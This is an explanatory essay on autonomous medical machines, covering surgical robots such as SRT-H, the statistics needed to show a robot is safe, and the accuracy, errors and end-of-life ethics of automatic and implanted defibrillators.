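Engineers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale adapted from self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a five-level version to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. The team screened almost 38,000 records and found 49 robots. No cleared robot had reached either of the top two levels, so the descriptions of those levels below follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

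| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci, for keyhole surgery |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Works out a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for new hips and knees |
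| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole operation with minimal human intervention | 0 | |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | |

TSolution One, one of the three most autonomous robots in American operating theatres, is a descendant of ROBODOC and was based on an idea from the 1980s. The other two guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Clinical data supported the clearance of only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at Level 3. Most of the rest reached the market because their makers showed they were similar enough to an older device.

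Experts disagree about where some machines belong on the scale. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea to correct eyesight. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report on medical equipment that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In bone milling, software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. Someone who looks mainly at execution will therefore grade the robot higher than someone who looks at selection. Most of the judgement lies in selection, so a high level on the scale doesn't necessarily mean that a machine has taken over any judgement.

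The same caution applies to the most advanced robot now in a trial on people. MedTech Dive reports that Monogram Technologies received US clearance for a semi-autonomous knee robot in March 2025. That summer, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, a fully autonomous version sawed the bone for a patient's knee replacement. The trial is to cover 102 operations with three months of follow-up, which is long enough to notice torn tendons and infections but far too short to show whether the implants last. Zimmer Biomet (2026), which bought Monogram, said in February that the autonomous version was still in clinical trials and described it as guided by the surgeon and based on CT scans. It therefore seems closer to ROBODOC than to a machine that finds its own target. According to ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet Adds to String of Enabling Technology Deals*, the launch is planned for late 2027 or early 2028.

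In surgery on soft tissue, which moves and changes shape, the autonomous robots used on patients mainly control the camera. Axel Krieger, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the American regulator had recently approved a system whose camera follows the operation without anyone steering it. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a camera robot that did this through complete operations on living subjects, giving the surgeon a better view and less strain than a human assistant did. If a camera robot makes a mistake, the surgeon loses sight of the tissue for a moment and can stop, whereas a mistake with a blade may be permanent.

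### From STAR to SRT-H

Krieger's group had already used an autonomous robot on living soft tissue. In a study published in 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitched cut bowel back together in four live pigs. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, its stitches were more consistent in spacing and size than those of expert surgeons. But The Independent reports that STAR needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled setting.

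The group's next robot learned from examples. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, a system that used an ordinary da Vinci robot to perform the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal. The gallbladder is a small bag under the liver that stores bile. To remove it, a surgeon clears away the tissue around two tubes, the cystic duct (which carries bile) and the cystic artery, then closes each tube with clips, cuts it, and peels the gallbladder off the liver.

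SRT-H's software consists of two policies, which in robotics are programs that turn sensor data into the next action. The high-level policy produces instructions in words, and the low-level policy moves the arms. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how they work together.

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body.
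2. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a correction flag, which marks whether something has gone slightly wrong, and an instruction for putting it right, such as moving the right arm to the right.
3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the instruction for the next step. If the flag is on, it receives the correction instead.
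4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and produces roughly the next two seconds of movement.
5. The cycle repeats. The robot pauses whenever a person has to load a clip or change a tool.

Because the instructions are in ordinary words, a person watching can read what the robot is about to do and correct it by speaking.

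Both policies came from imitation learning, in which engineers adjust a program until its output matches what people did in the same situation. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the recordings in *ImitateCholec*, with more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident performed the demonstrations.

About 5,200 of the demonstrations show recovery from a mistake. The research assistants deliberately misplaced an instrument, as if it had missed its grip or drifted to one side, and then recorded how to correct the error and finish the step. A program trained only on perfect runs has no example to follow once an instrument is a few millimetres out of place, so a small error tends to lead to a larger one. During training, the flag was on for the recovery recordings and off for the ordinary ones, so the software learned to treat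 the two situations differently.

The clipping and cutting takes 17 steps, eight of which only return an arm to its starting position. First, one arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder. The other arm then puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning after each clip and after the cut, and does the same on the right tube.

The researchers tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. It completed every step on all eight, and no one had to take over. It corrected its own mistakes an average of six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows some of these corrections, including one in which the clip applier closes in on both tubes before it is directed to a single tube. The high-level policy gave the right next step 97% of the time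 but the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction was probably harmless in most cases because another followed three seconds later.

In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so that people could step in.

The robot also had a lot of help. In the recordings, people had already cleared the tissue around the duct and the artery, a third robotic arm held the gallbladder nearly upright, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. The team excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. The organs were on a bench, so they didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The robot still performed well when the researchers coloured one gallbladder with red dye, but this tested only its response to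 a change of colour, not to blood that keeps flowing and covers the tissue beneath it.

### Unfamiliar tissue and live animals

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same laboratory, measured how much worse such robots perform when the tissue does not resemble their training material. The team trained programs to pick up a surgical needle from a practice pad and to cut the clipped tube on a model gallbladder, then tested each program 20 times on each of several materials. The table shows the results for ACT, a standard imitation-learning program, before and after the team added videos of surgery on real tissue to its training.

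| Task and test material | Successes in 20, practice material only | Successes in 20, with surgical videos |
|---|---|---|
| Needle on a suture pad, as in training | 17 | 17 |
| Needle on pig liver and gallbladder | 1 | 10 |
| Needle on chicken breast with fake blood | 1 | 4 |
| Cutting on a model gallbladder, as in training | 16 | 17 |
| Cutting on a normal gallbladder | 3 | 14 |
| Cutting on an abnormal gallbladder | 3 | 10 |

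Doubling the number of demonstrations on the suture pad did not help ACT on pig tissue, where it never succeeded, although it succeeded 19 times in 20 on the pad. Videos of real surgery helped a great deal, even though they contain no record of how the instruments moved. Chen and colleagues had to estimate the movements from the images, with an average error of 6 to 10 mm in the instrument's position. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the needle programs on the same videos without these estimates, so the programs were learning from the movements as well as from the look of the tissue.

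In the abnormal gallbladders, the duct and the artery were either swapped or not fully exposed. None of the three programs the team tested cut more than 10 of 20 correctly. Programs trained only on practice material often misjudged depth or went to the wrong tube. Misjudged depth also caused most of the failures in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, where robots tried to catch a surgeon's thread above a silicone pad. Better cameras might solve the depth problem, but a robot with perfect depth perception could still go to the wrong tube.

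Live animals are a harder test. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot in Seoul to remove a rabbit's appendix. They clipped small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations in four live rabbits, and then used the robot on four others. One arm gripped and lifted the appendix, and the other cut through it with an electrically heated instrument. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which a learned program had operated such an instrument in a living animal.

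The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit on its joints stopped it before the learned program had moved anything. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The surgeon did much of the work in the successful operations too. In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed control to the robot for 15 to 34 seconds. While the robot operated, the surgeon pressed a key to tell it which of four phases it was in (approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting). The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but with the camera they used in the live rabbits, its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

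Within each phase, the robot moved precisely. An instrument's shaft has to pivot at the point where it enters the body, or it strains the wound. The robot stayed within 0.84 mm of that point, and every error above the 5 mm safety limit logged that day occurred while a person was controlling the arms.

Yee and colleagues also found a problem with how engineers often choose between programs, which is to prefer the one whose movements come closest to those in recordings not used to train it. In simulated operations, several versions that scored better on this measure were more dangerous. As the team retrained more of the vision software, the average difference from the surgeon's movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of runs that ended in a serious error at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. Close imitation is therefore poor evidence of safety, because a program can match a surgeon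 almost everywhere and still fail at the few moments that matter.

Work on live pigs has also begun. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at the university, presented an experiment in November in which a robot performed part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. Krieger had announced this step in 2025 and expected a first study in people to follow if it proved safe. Pictures from such experiments can make a robot look more independent than it is. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two robots with human-like bodies that stood at the operating table and removed gallbladders from two live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled the operating robot from a console throughout.

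### How many successes would show that a robot is safe

Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a high failure rate. If a robot fails in a proportion *p* of operations, and the operations are independent, the chance that it completes eight without a failure is (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance is 43% when *p* is 10% and 5% when *p* is 31%. The eight gallbladder operations therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 31%. For the three rabbits in which the Seoul program actually ran, the corresponding limit is 63%.

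For longer runs, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* successes and no failures is about 3/*n*. Surgeons commonly estimate that they seriously injure the bile duct in about 0.3% of keyhole gallbladder removals. To show that a robot's rate is below that figure, researchers would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury. If one injury occurred, they would need nearly 1,600 operations in all.

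Counting steps instead of operations gives the same upper limit. SRT-H completed 136 steps without a lasting failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate for a single step at about 2.2%. At that rate, the chance of at least one lasting failure in the 17 steps of an operation is again about 31%.

Long procedures are hard to automate mainly because small risks add up. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the operation, the whole operation succeeds only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). For the operation to fail less than 0.3% of the time, each step could fail no more than about once in 5,700 attempts. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, however, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the operation succeeds 98% of the time. SRT-H needed about six corrections per operation, so without them it would hardly ever have finished.

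Correction helps only with errors the robot can undo. It can try again after a missed grip, and usually after a badly placed clip, but it can't rejoin a duct it has cut. Two of the 17 steps are cuts, and a check immediately before each is probably worth more than further improving the other 15.

A supervising surgeon can also correct a robot's errors. If the robot goes wrong in 1% of operations and the surgeon catches seven out of ten of these errors in time, the patient is harmed in 0.3% of cases. The robot alone would therefore not have to match a surgeon's record. Researchers would have to measure how often surgeons catch the errors in time, and the operations on eight pig gallbladders provide no data on that because no one had to intervene.

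All these calculations also assume that future cases resemble the ones in the test. A thousand successes on healthy organs with the duct already exposed would be weak evidence of how a robot would handle an inflamed gallbladder. Unberath said in his presentation that accuracy and repeatability are a large part of the evidence for a machine that carries out a fixed plan, such as some robots for eye and bone surgery, but that a machine that chooses its next move must also be tested across the range of anatomy, events and operating rooms it will encounter. His group uses digital copies of operating rooms to run through many variations with few resources. Simulation can expose weaknesses, but it will not reveal a failure that the designers did not think to simulate.

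### When to stop or convert

In gallbladder removal, surgeons most want to avoid mistaking the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut, for the cystic duct. Cutting the common bile duct can cause lasting liver damage, and the patient may need major reconstructive surgery. Surgeons therefore try to reach what they call the critical view of safety before they cut anything. They clear the fat and scar tissue from the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and check that exactly two tubes run into the gallbladder.

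Sometimes surgeons can't get that view. Repeated inflammation can fuse the duct, the artery and the liver into a mass in which they are hard to tell apart. The surgeon can then keep dissecting, ask a colleague to look, take an X-ray of the ducts, remove only part of the gallbladder, or insert a drain and come back another day. The surgeon can also convert, which means switching from keyhole surgery to opening the abdomen. Conversion lets the surgeon see and feel the tissue directly, but recovery is slower and the anatomy may be no clearer. No rule settles which option is best, so the surgeon has to judge based on how ill the patient is, how much experience the surgeon has with each method, and who else is in the building.

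When there is bleeding, the surgeon has to make the same kind of choice much faster. The surgeon can press on the spot and wait, or try to clip the vessel. The patient loses blood while the surgeon waits, but a clip placed blindly in a pool of blood may close the bile duct or the artery that feeds the liver. The surgeon has to judge how fast the patient is bleeding, whether pressure is working, and when to open the abdomen.

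Recognising anatomy is the part of this that a robot is most likely to learn from demonstrations. Hospitals have many surgical videos, and adding videos raised ACT's score on abnormal gallbladders from 3 in 20 to 10 in 20. That is still far too low, but the improvement is encouraging, and software is already good at interpreting symptoms. The rarest variations will remain hard to recognise because few videos show them.

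SRT-H learned to recover from errors such as a missed grip, which research assistants could stage as often as they liked on organs from dead pigs. The response to bleeding is harder to teach this way because no one may tear a patient's artery to record how a surgeon stops the bleeding. Researchers can stage bleeding in anaesthetised animals or simulators, or collect videos of accidental bleeding, in which blood often hides the crucial seconds.

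The decision to stop is largely missing from the demonstrations. Before publishing the SRT-H recordings, Hansen and colleagues checked that each one showed a complete and correctly executed step. This is sensible for teaching clipping, but a program trained on the recordings has no example of someone examining the anatomy and deciding to leave it alone. Videos of converted operations would supply such examples, but they would not show whether conversion was right, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. Surgeons also differ in how readily they convert, and a program that imitated them would pick up their average habit, even if they were too confident or too cautious. To do better, it would have to learn from patients' later outcomes.

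A robot could stop when the tissue looks unfamiliar and leave the decision to the surgeon. The joint limit that halted the arm in the fourth rabbit worked this way, but unfamiliar anatomy is much harder to detect than a joint angle. In the live rabbits, the software misidentified the phase after only a change of camera.

This arrangement also depends on a surgeon who is ready to take over. Krieger suggests that a surgeon who is tired late in the day could watch the robot do parts of the operation and intervene if necessary. A tired surgeon has good reason to want help with the cutting, but tiredness also makes people worse at watching. Automation bias is another risk, because someone who has seen several hundred uneventful operations may be slow to believe that this one is going wrong. If robots take over the routine cases, surgeons will also have less practice for the difficult ones that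 the robots hand back.

Some reasons for stopping concern the patient's life more than the anatomy. A frail patient may prefer a drain and continuing symptoms to a long open operation, and weighing these options requires moral deliberation. Surgeons can do much of this with the patient before the operation, when discussing consent. During the operation, the surgeon or robot still has to notice if the risks have changed so much that the earlier agreement may no longer fit. None of the experiments on autonomous surgery has tested this ability.

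### Who is blamed for harm

At present, responsibility for what a surgical robot does usually falls on the surgeon. Lee and colleagues note that the Level 2 and Level 3 robots on the American market limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and choose what the robot will do, which also makes the surgeon responsible. Manufacturers want to keep this arrangement as their robots do more. In November, Zimmer Biomet (2026) summed up its plans for autonomous orthopaedic surgery as "transfer surgeon burden, not control".

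The iRobotSurgeon survey, which Jamjoom and colleagues published in 2022, asked 2,191 members of the public from 78 countries to read five invented cases in which a patient came to harm. They had to say whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible. Fewer people blamed the surgeon as the robot took over more of the decisions, but some still did when the surgeon had played no part in the decision. Respondents did not clearly agree on whom to blame when the robot was fully autonomous.

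Jamjoom and colleagues took this as support for the worry that surgeons will become "moral crumple zones". Like the part of a car built to absorb the impact of a crash, the person closest to a machine may absorb the blame for its failures while having little power to prevent them. The survey measured opinions about imaginary cases, so it cannot show who ought to be responsible, and disagreement among respondents does not prove that a responsibility gap exists. A company that sold a robot after testing it on eight organs, or a hospital that let one surgeon supervise three operations at once, could fairly be held responsible for what followed.

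The law could also settle who pays, for example by making the manufacturer liable for anything the robot does without a surgeon's instruction. Blame depends more on what the surgeon could have done to prevent the error. In the Seoul experiment, the robot applied the cutting current for three to five seconds per rabbit. A surgeon who studied the scans for an hour and approved a bad plan has made a mistake of their own, but it would be harsh to say the same of one who had three seconds to notice that the robot was cutting the wrong tube.

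## Defibrillators that decide when to shock

An automatic defibrillator determines whether to send an electric shock through someone's heart, often with no doctor present. Giving a needless shock or failing to give a necessary one can kill. A surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot is supposed to catch its mistakes, but most people who use a defibrillator couldn't do that because they can't read a heart rhythm. Hardly anyone objects to the implanted version, which doctors first put in a person in 1980, or to the portable versions for use outside the body, which followed within a few years.

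### How an external defibrillator reads the heart

The heart pumps because an electrical signal spreads through its muscle in a regular pattern. In ventricular fibrillation, the main pumping chambers quiver chaotically and move no blood. In ventricular tachycardia, they beat so fast that they may pump very little. A strong shock can stop either rhythm and let the heart's natural rhythm resume. A shock does not help in asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity, or when the electrical rhythm is orderly but the muscle is too weak to pump.

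An automated external defibrillator, or AED, is the box that hangs on the wall in many stations and gyms. It works as follows.

1. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal and later carry the shock.
2. The AED tells everyone to keep clear, because touching or moving the patient distorts the signal, and records for several seconds.
3. Software measures features such as the height, speed and regularity of the waves, and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not.
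4. If the rhythm is shockable, the AED charges. Otherwise it tells the bystander to continue chest compressions.
5. After about two minutes of compressions, the AED repeats the analysis.

Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) distinguish semi-automatic AEDs, which deliver a shock when the rescuer presses a button, from fully automatic ones, which deliver it without anyone pressing anything. The semi-automatic type therefore keeps a human in the loop to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, not to judge the rhythm. In a simulation described in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 94% of laypeople did not clear others away before the shock. The council considers the risk to rescuers low.

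Blood stops moving when compressions stop for the analysis, but continuing them obscures the heart's electrical signal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that one commercial algorithm recognised every case of fibrillation in clean recordings, but only about 72% of cases in recordings disturbed by compressions.

In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) tested a way around this with the Paris Fire Brigade. A minute into a round of compressions, their AED produces a first result from 16 seconds of signal disturbed by the compressions. If the rhythm seems shockable, the AED prompts rescuers to pause and checks again on five seconds of clean signal. If not, compressions continue for the full two minutes. Hearts that return to fibrillation after a shock usually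 do so within a minute, so the early check can bring the next shock forward. In 28% of patients, it also interrupted compressions at least once, typically for ten seconds, for a rhythm that needed no shock.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A defibrillator's sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which it advises a shock, and its specificity is the share of non-shockable rhythms for which it advises none. The American Heart Association published targets for both in 1997 that researchers still use. The table compares these targets with the results of the Paris study, in which some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer.

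| Rhythm | Correct advice | Target | Paris result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% (657 of 692) |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% (617 of 619) |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% (1,077 of 1,085) |

The target is strictest for normal rhythms, which makes sense because a shock can throw a healthy heart into fibrillation. Sixteen normal rhythms are too few to test it, because even with no errors the true error rate could be as high as 17%. The study also included only patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at the first analysis, so the figures exclude any fibrillation it missed at that point. All 35 misses came from the checks during or just after compressions, and a later analysis could still catch most of them.

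An earlier Dutch study, *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017), covers ordinary use better. It examined 1,114 recordings and found a sensitivity of 99% for clear fibrillation and a specificity of 98%. Of 1,091 recommendations to shock, 44 were wrong. The researchers traced 15 of these to the device and 28 to the operator or the circumstances. Only two of the 44 led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm.

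Operators also failed to deliver 33 shocks that the AED had advised, switched it off in eight cases, and removed it in 17. Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of the errors. These devices would not need anyone to press the button, but a bystander could still move the patient during the analysis, and a wrong recommendation would then lead straight to a shock.

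Trained staff read heart rhythms nearly as well as an AED. In a small Danish pilot study, *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest*, Betzer and Lyngby (2016) showed the same 20 rhythms to 14 ambulance workers and an AED. The workers classified 93% correctly, taking an average of 6.4 seconds per rhythm, and the AED classified all of them correctly in 6.7 seconds. The AED's main advantage is that it can be kept in places where there are no ambulance workers, such as railway stations.

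Suppose rescuers use an AED with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity on 1,000 people, 300 of whom have a shockable rhythm.

| Invented case | Shock advised | No shock advised |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shockable rhythms | 285 correct | 15 missed |
| 700 non-shockable rhythms | 7 wrong | 693 correct |

Nearly 98% of the recommended shocks are correct (285 of 292). The proportion of shockable rhythms is realistic, since 28.7% of patients in an American registry received a shock before reaching hospital in 2021, according to the American Heart Association's *AED Fact Sheet*.

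If only ten of the 1,000 people had a shockable rhythm, perhaps because bystanders attached the AED to everyone who fainted, the same device would advise about ten correct shocks and ten wrong ones. Its good record therefore depends partly on the bystander, who must notice that someone is unresponsive and not breathing normally before fetching it.

### Survival with public defibrillators

*Public-Access Defibrillation* (2004) reports a randomised trial at 24 American and Canadian centres. The trial found that trained volunteers could use AEDs safely and that this saved lives, particularly in public places where someone was likely to witness the collapse.

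Later studies are larger but not randomised. *National AED registries and coordinated AED systems as a system-level intervention* summarises Japanese data on 43,762 people who collapsed with ventricular fibrillation in front of a bystander. A month later, 38.5% of those who had received a shock from a public defibrillator were alive with good brain function, compared with 18.2% of the others. The odds of such a recovery were about 2.8 times as high with a public defibrillator, or twice as high after adjusting for other differences between the patients. Those differences explain part of the raw gap, but the benefit still looks large.

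Few patients get this benefit. According to the American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025), a bystander used an AED in only 7.9% of American cardiac arrests outside hospital in 2024, and 10.5% of patients survived to leave hospital. Most people collapse at home, where there is seldom an AED. Public AEDs have not raised survival dramatically, despite the high expectations that Cabañas, Sasson and colleagues (2025) recall in *American Heart Association Automated External Defibrillator Symposium*. A more accurate algorithm would help little, because usually no AED reaches the patient in time.

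### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, treats the same rhythms from inside the body. A doctor usually places it under the skin below the collarbone and threads a wire through a vein into the heart. Some patients receive an ICD after surviving a cardiac arrest, and others because a weak heart puts them at high risk of one.

1. The ICD senses each heartbeat through the wire and measures the time since the previous one. At 230 beats a minute, for example, the gap is about 0.26 seconds.
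2. If enough beats in a row come faster than a limit set by the doctor, the ICD registers a possible dangerous rhythm.
3. In many devices, software then checks whether the rhythm began in the upper chambers of the heart, where a fast rhythm is usually less dangerous. It may compare the timing of the chambers, the regularity of the beats or the shape of the waves.
4. For some tachycardias, the ICD first sends a short burst of rapid, usually painless pulses to interrupt the rhythm.
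5. If that fails, or if the rhythm is fibrillation, the ICD charges and delivers a shock. It then checks the rhythm and can shock again.

An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock without anyone approving it, and usually without anyone watching. The doctor and patient exercise their judgement beforehand, when they decide on the implant and the doctor sets its limits.

Turakhia (2010), in *Sudden Cardiac Death and Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, reports that implants lowered mortality in randomised trials of patients whose main pumping chamber ejects 35% or less of its blood with each beat. In SCD-HeFT, a trial of about 2,500 people with heart failure, 22% of the implant group died over almost four years, compared with 29% of the placebo group, a difference of about one life saved for every 14 implants.

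A correct shock may still fail. Relias Media's *Causes of Death in the AVID Trial* describes 24 patients who apparently died of a rhythm disturbance despite having an implant. Researchers could read only seven of the devices. Three had detected the rhythm and delivered shocks that did not stop it, and the other four had detected no fast rhythm.

### Inappropriate shocks

An inappropriate shock is one that an ICD gives for something other than a dangerous rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Common causes are a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, a broken wire, and a device that counts one heartbeat twice. Patients are often awake during the shock, which is painful.

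*Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* reports that one in eight patients with a modern ICD had an appropriate shock during a median follow-up of just over four years. Inappropriate shocks were about a fifth as common. Inappropriate shocks are more common with newer designs that keep the wire out of the veins and the heart. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* gives a first-year rate of 7.1% for a device with its wire under the breastbone, and 6.7% to 8.7% for devices with the wire just under the skin.

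Doctors can reduce inappropriate shocks by changing the ICD's settings. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, 22% of young patients received an inappropriate shock, in some cases because exercise had raised their heart rate. After doctors raised the heart rate at which the ICD detects fibrillation, eventually to between 230 and 250 beats a minute, and made the device wait longer before treating, inappropriate shocks fell quickly and the devices did not miss more of the dangerous rhythms.

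Inappropriate shocks may also shorten lives, but this is uncertain. Older studies linked them to 1.5 to 2 times the mortality rate, but *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes a later analysis of five trials that linked only a first appropriate shock to a higher risk of death. This suggests that much of the higher mortality in the older studies came from the patients' underlying disease.

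### Shocks to dying patients

Whether a shock counts as appropriate depends on the heart rhythm and the device's settings, not on whether the patient wants to be rescued. Someone dying of cancer or heart failure may go into fibrillation. The ICD correctly detects the rhythm and shocks, perhaps repeatedly, although the shock can't cure the illness. Foley, in *Toward a Less Painful Death*, recounts a nurse practitioner's report of a man in home hospice care who received 33 shocks as he lay dying in his wife's arms.

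Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues (2018), in *The incidence and impact of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks*, reviewed 15 studies of patients who died with an active ICD. In studies that covered all causes of death, 17% to 32% of patients received shocks in the last month and 3% to 32% in the last 24 hours. The figures vary partly because many patients had older devices, or had already survived a dangerous rhythm and were more likely to have another. In one study, 31 patients received shocks on their last day. For 27 of them, the shocks were appropriate by the usual definition and would count as successes in a test of the device's accuracy.

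More recent figures are lower. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillators at the end of life* cites a Dutch study in which 9% of patients received shocks in their last month. Doctors had switched off the shocks in 42% of patients, and only 35% had ever discussed doing so.

Switching off an ICD's shocks is easy. *Device deactivation should be discussed when goals of medical care change* says that doing so is painless and reversible, does not cause immediate death, and does not stop the ICD from pacing a slow heart. In an emergency, staff can suspend the shocks with a magnet. Professional guidance has recommended discussing deactivation since 2010. According to *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, the European consensus is that doctors should raise the option before implantation, as part of informed consent, and document any decision to deactivate. The Dutch guideline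 also recommends raising it later, such as when the battery is changed or the patient's health declines.

Practice has improved slowly. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,606 patients of a Leiden hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. The share whose shocks were off when they died rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, with almost no increase after 2015. A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life. Doctors had switched off the shocks in 59% of patients who died of cancer but only 45% of those who died of heart failure, which is harder to predict because patients often get worse and then recover. Some patients whose shocks were still on died suddenly, so the ideal rate is below 100%.

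An ICD's shocks sometimes stay switched on even after an explicit decision against resuscitation. Gerstenfeld's *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* summarises a Swedish study of ICDs removed after death. About half the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, and in half of those the shocks were still active an hour before death. Gerstenfeld explains that the specialists who implant ICDs are often not involved in end-of-life care, while family doctors may not know that the patient has one. There is no responsibility gap here, because the people who could have switched off the shocks are responsible.

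### Whether switching off is killing

Some doctors and families hesitate to switch off an implanted defibrillator because turning off a life-saving device feels like killing. The usual reply is that the patient dies of the underlying disease, and the doctor has only withdrawn a treatment. It would also be strange if a patient who may refuse a shock from an AED had to accept one from an implant.

The appeal to the underlying disease does not settle the question, though. Suppose a greedy heir secretly switches off an otherwise healthy relative's ICD, and the relative dies of fibrillation a week later. Most people would call that killing, although the heart disease caused the death in the same way. The patient's refusal seems to matter more than the medical cause. Some philosophers would still distinguish between removing a protection and giving a lethal injection, even when the patient requests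 it, because only the injection introduces a new cause of death. Others see no moral difference but can also accept deactivation if it serves the patient's interests and wishes.

Another objection is that an implant becomes part of the patient. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* calls this the "biofixtures" argument. If it is right, switching off an implant is more like stopping an organ than removing a ventilator. The argument fits a defibrillator poorly because the device may never be needed. In Leiden, 56% of the patients never received appropriate treatment from their ICD.

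The argument is stronger for a pacemaker that produces every heartbeat, because the patient may die soon after a doctor turns it off. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* reports that American specialists consider it permissible to turn off either device, even if the patient is not terminally ill, but that there is less agreement in Europe about pacemakers. German law on this is unsettled. Dying patients seldom need their pacemakers turned off anyway, because pacing is usually imperceptible and rarely prolongs dying.

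### Why people accept these machines

Prior consent cannot be the general explanation, because a patient who needs an AED is unconscious and has usually never discussed defibrillation with anyone. ICD patients consent to the implant but may not have understood what they agreed to. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2016) reports on studies in which many patients did not know that a doctor could switch off the shocks.

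People rely on an AED because no trained person is there, and on an ICD because nobody can stand beside a patient for years. Lack of time is a weaker explanation. The chance of survival falls with every minute of fibrillation, but the Danish ambulance workers read a rhythm as quickly as the AED did. Urgency alone also does not make a machine's decision acceptable, since people dispute the use of weapons that act within seconds too.

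Doctors and regulators have good reason to trust defibrillators because they can measure the devices' errors. They can compare each recommendation with a recorded rhythm, and they have agreed on accuracy targets. These measurements probably matter less to the public, few of whom know the figures. Patients accept ICDs with a noticeable error rate, presumably because they would rather risk a painful, unnecessary shock than a sudden death.

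This measurement is possible because the task is narrow, which also limits what the machine decides. An AED only chooses between ways of trying to save the patient, and never decides that someone should die. If it advises no shock, the rescuer continues compressions and the AED checks again. An error can still be fatal.

An agreed goal seems to matter most, because people stop accepting the device's decisions when the goal changes. An ICD may detect the same rhythm equally accurately in a patient who hopes to live for years and in one who has days left and has refused resuscitation. Doctors want the device to shock the first patient and advise switching it off for the second. A do-not-resuscitate order is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a decisive fact that the formula lacks. The ICD could be programmed to account for the order, but the patient and the doctor would still have to decide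 on it first. In Leiden, doctors often left the matter until the last day.

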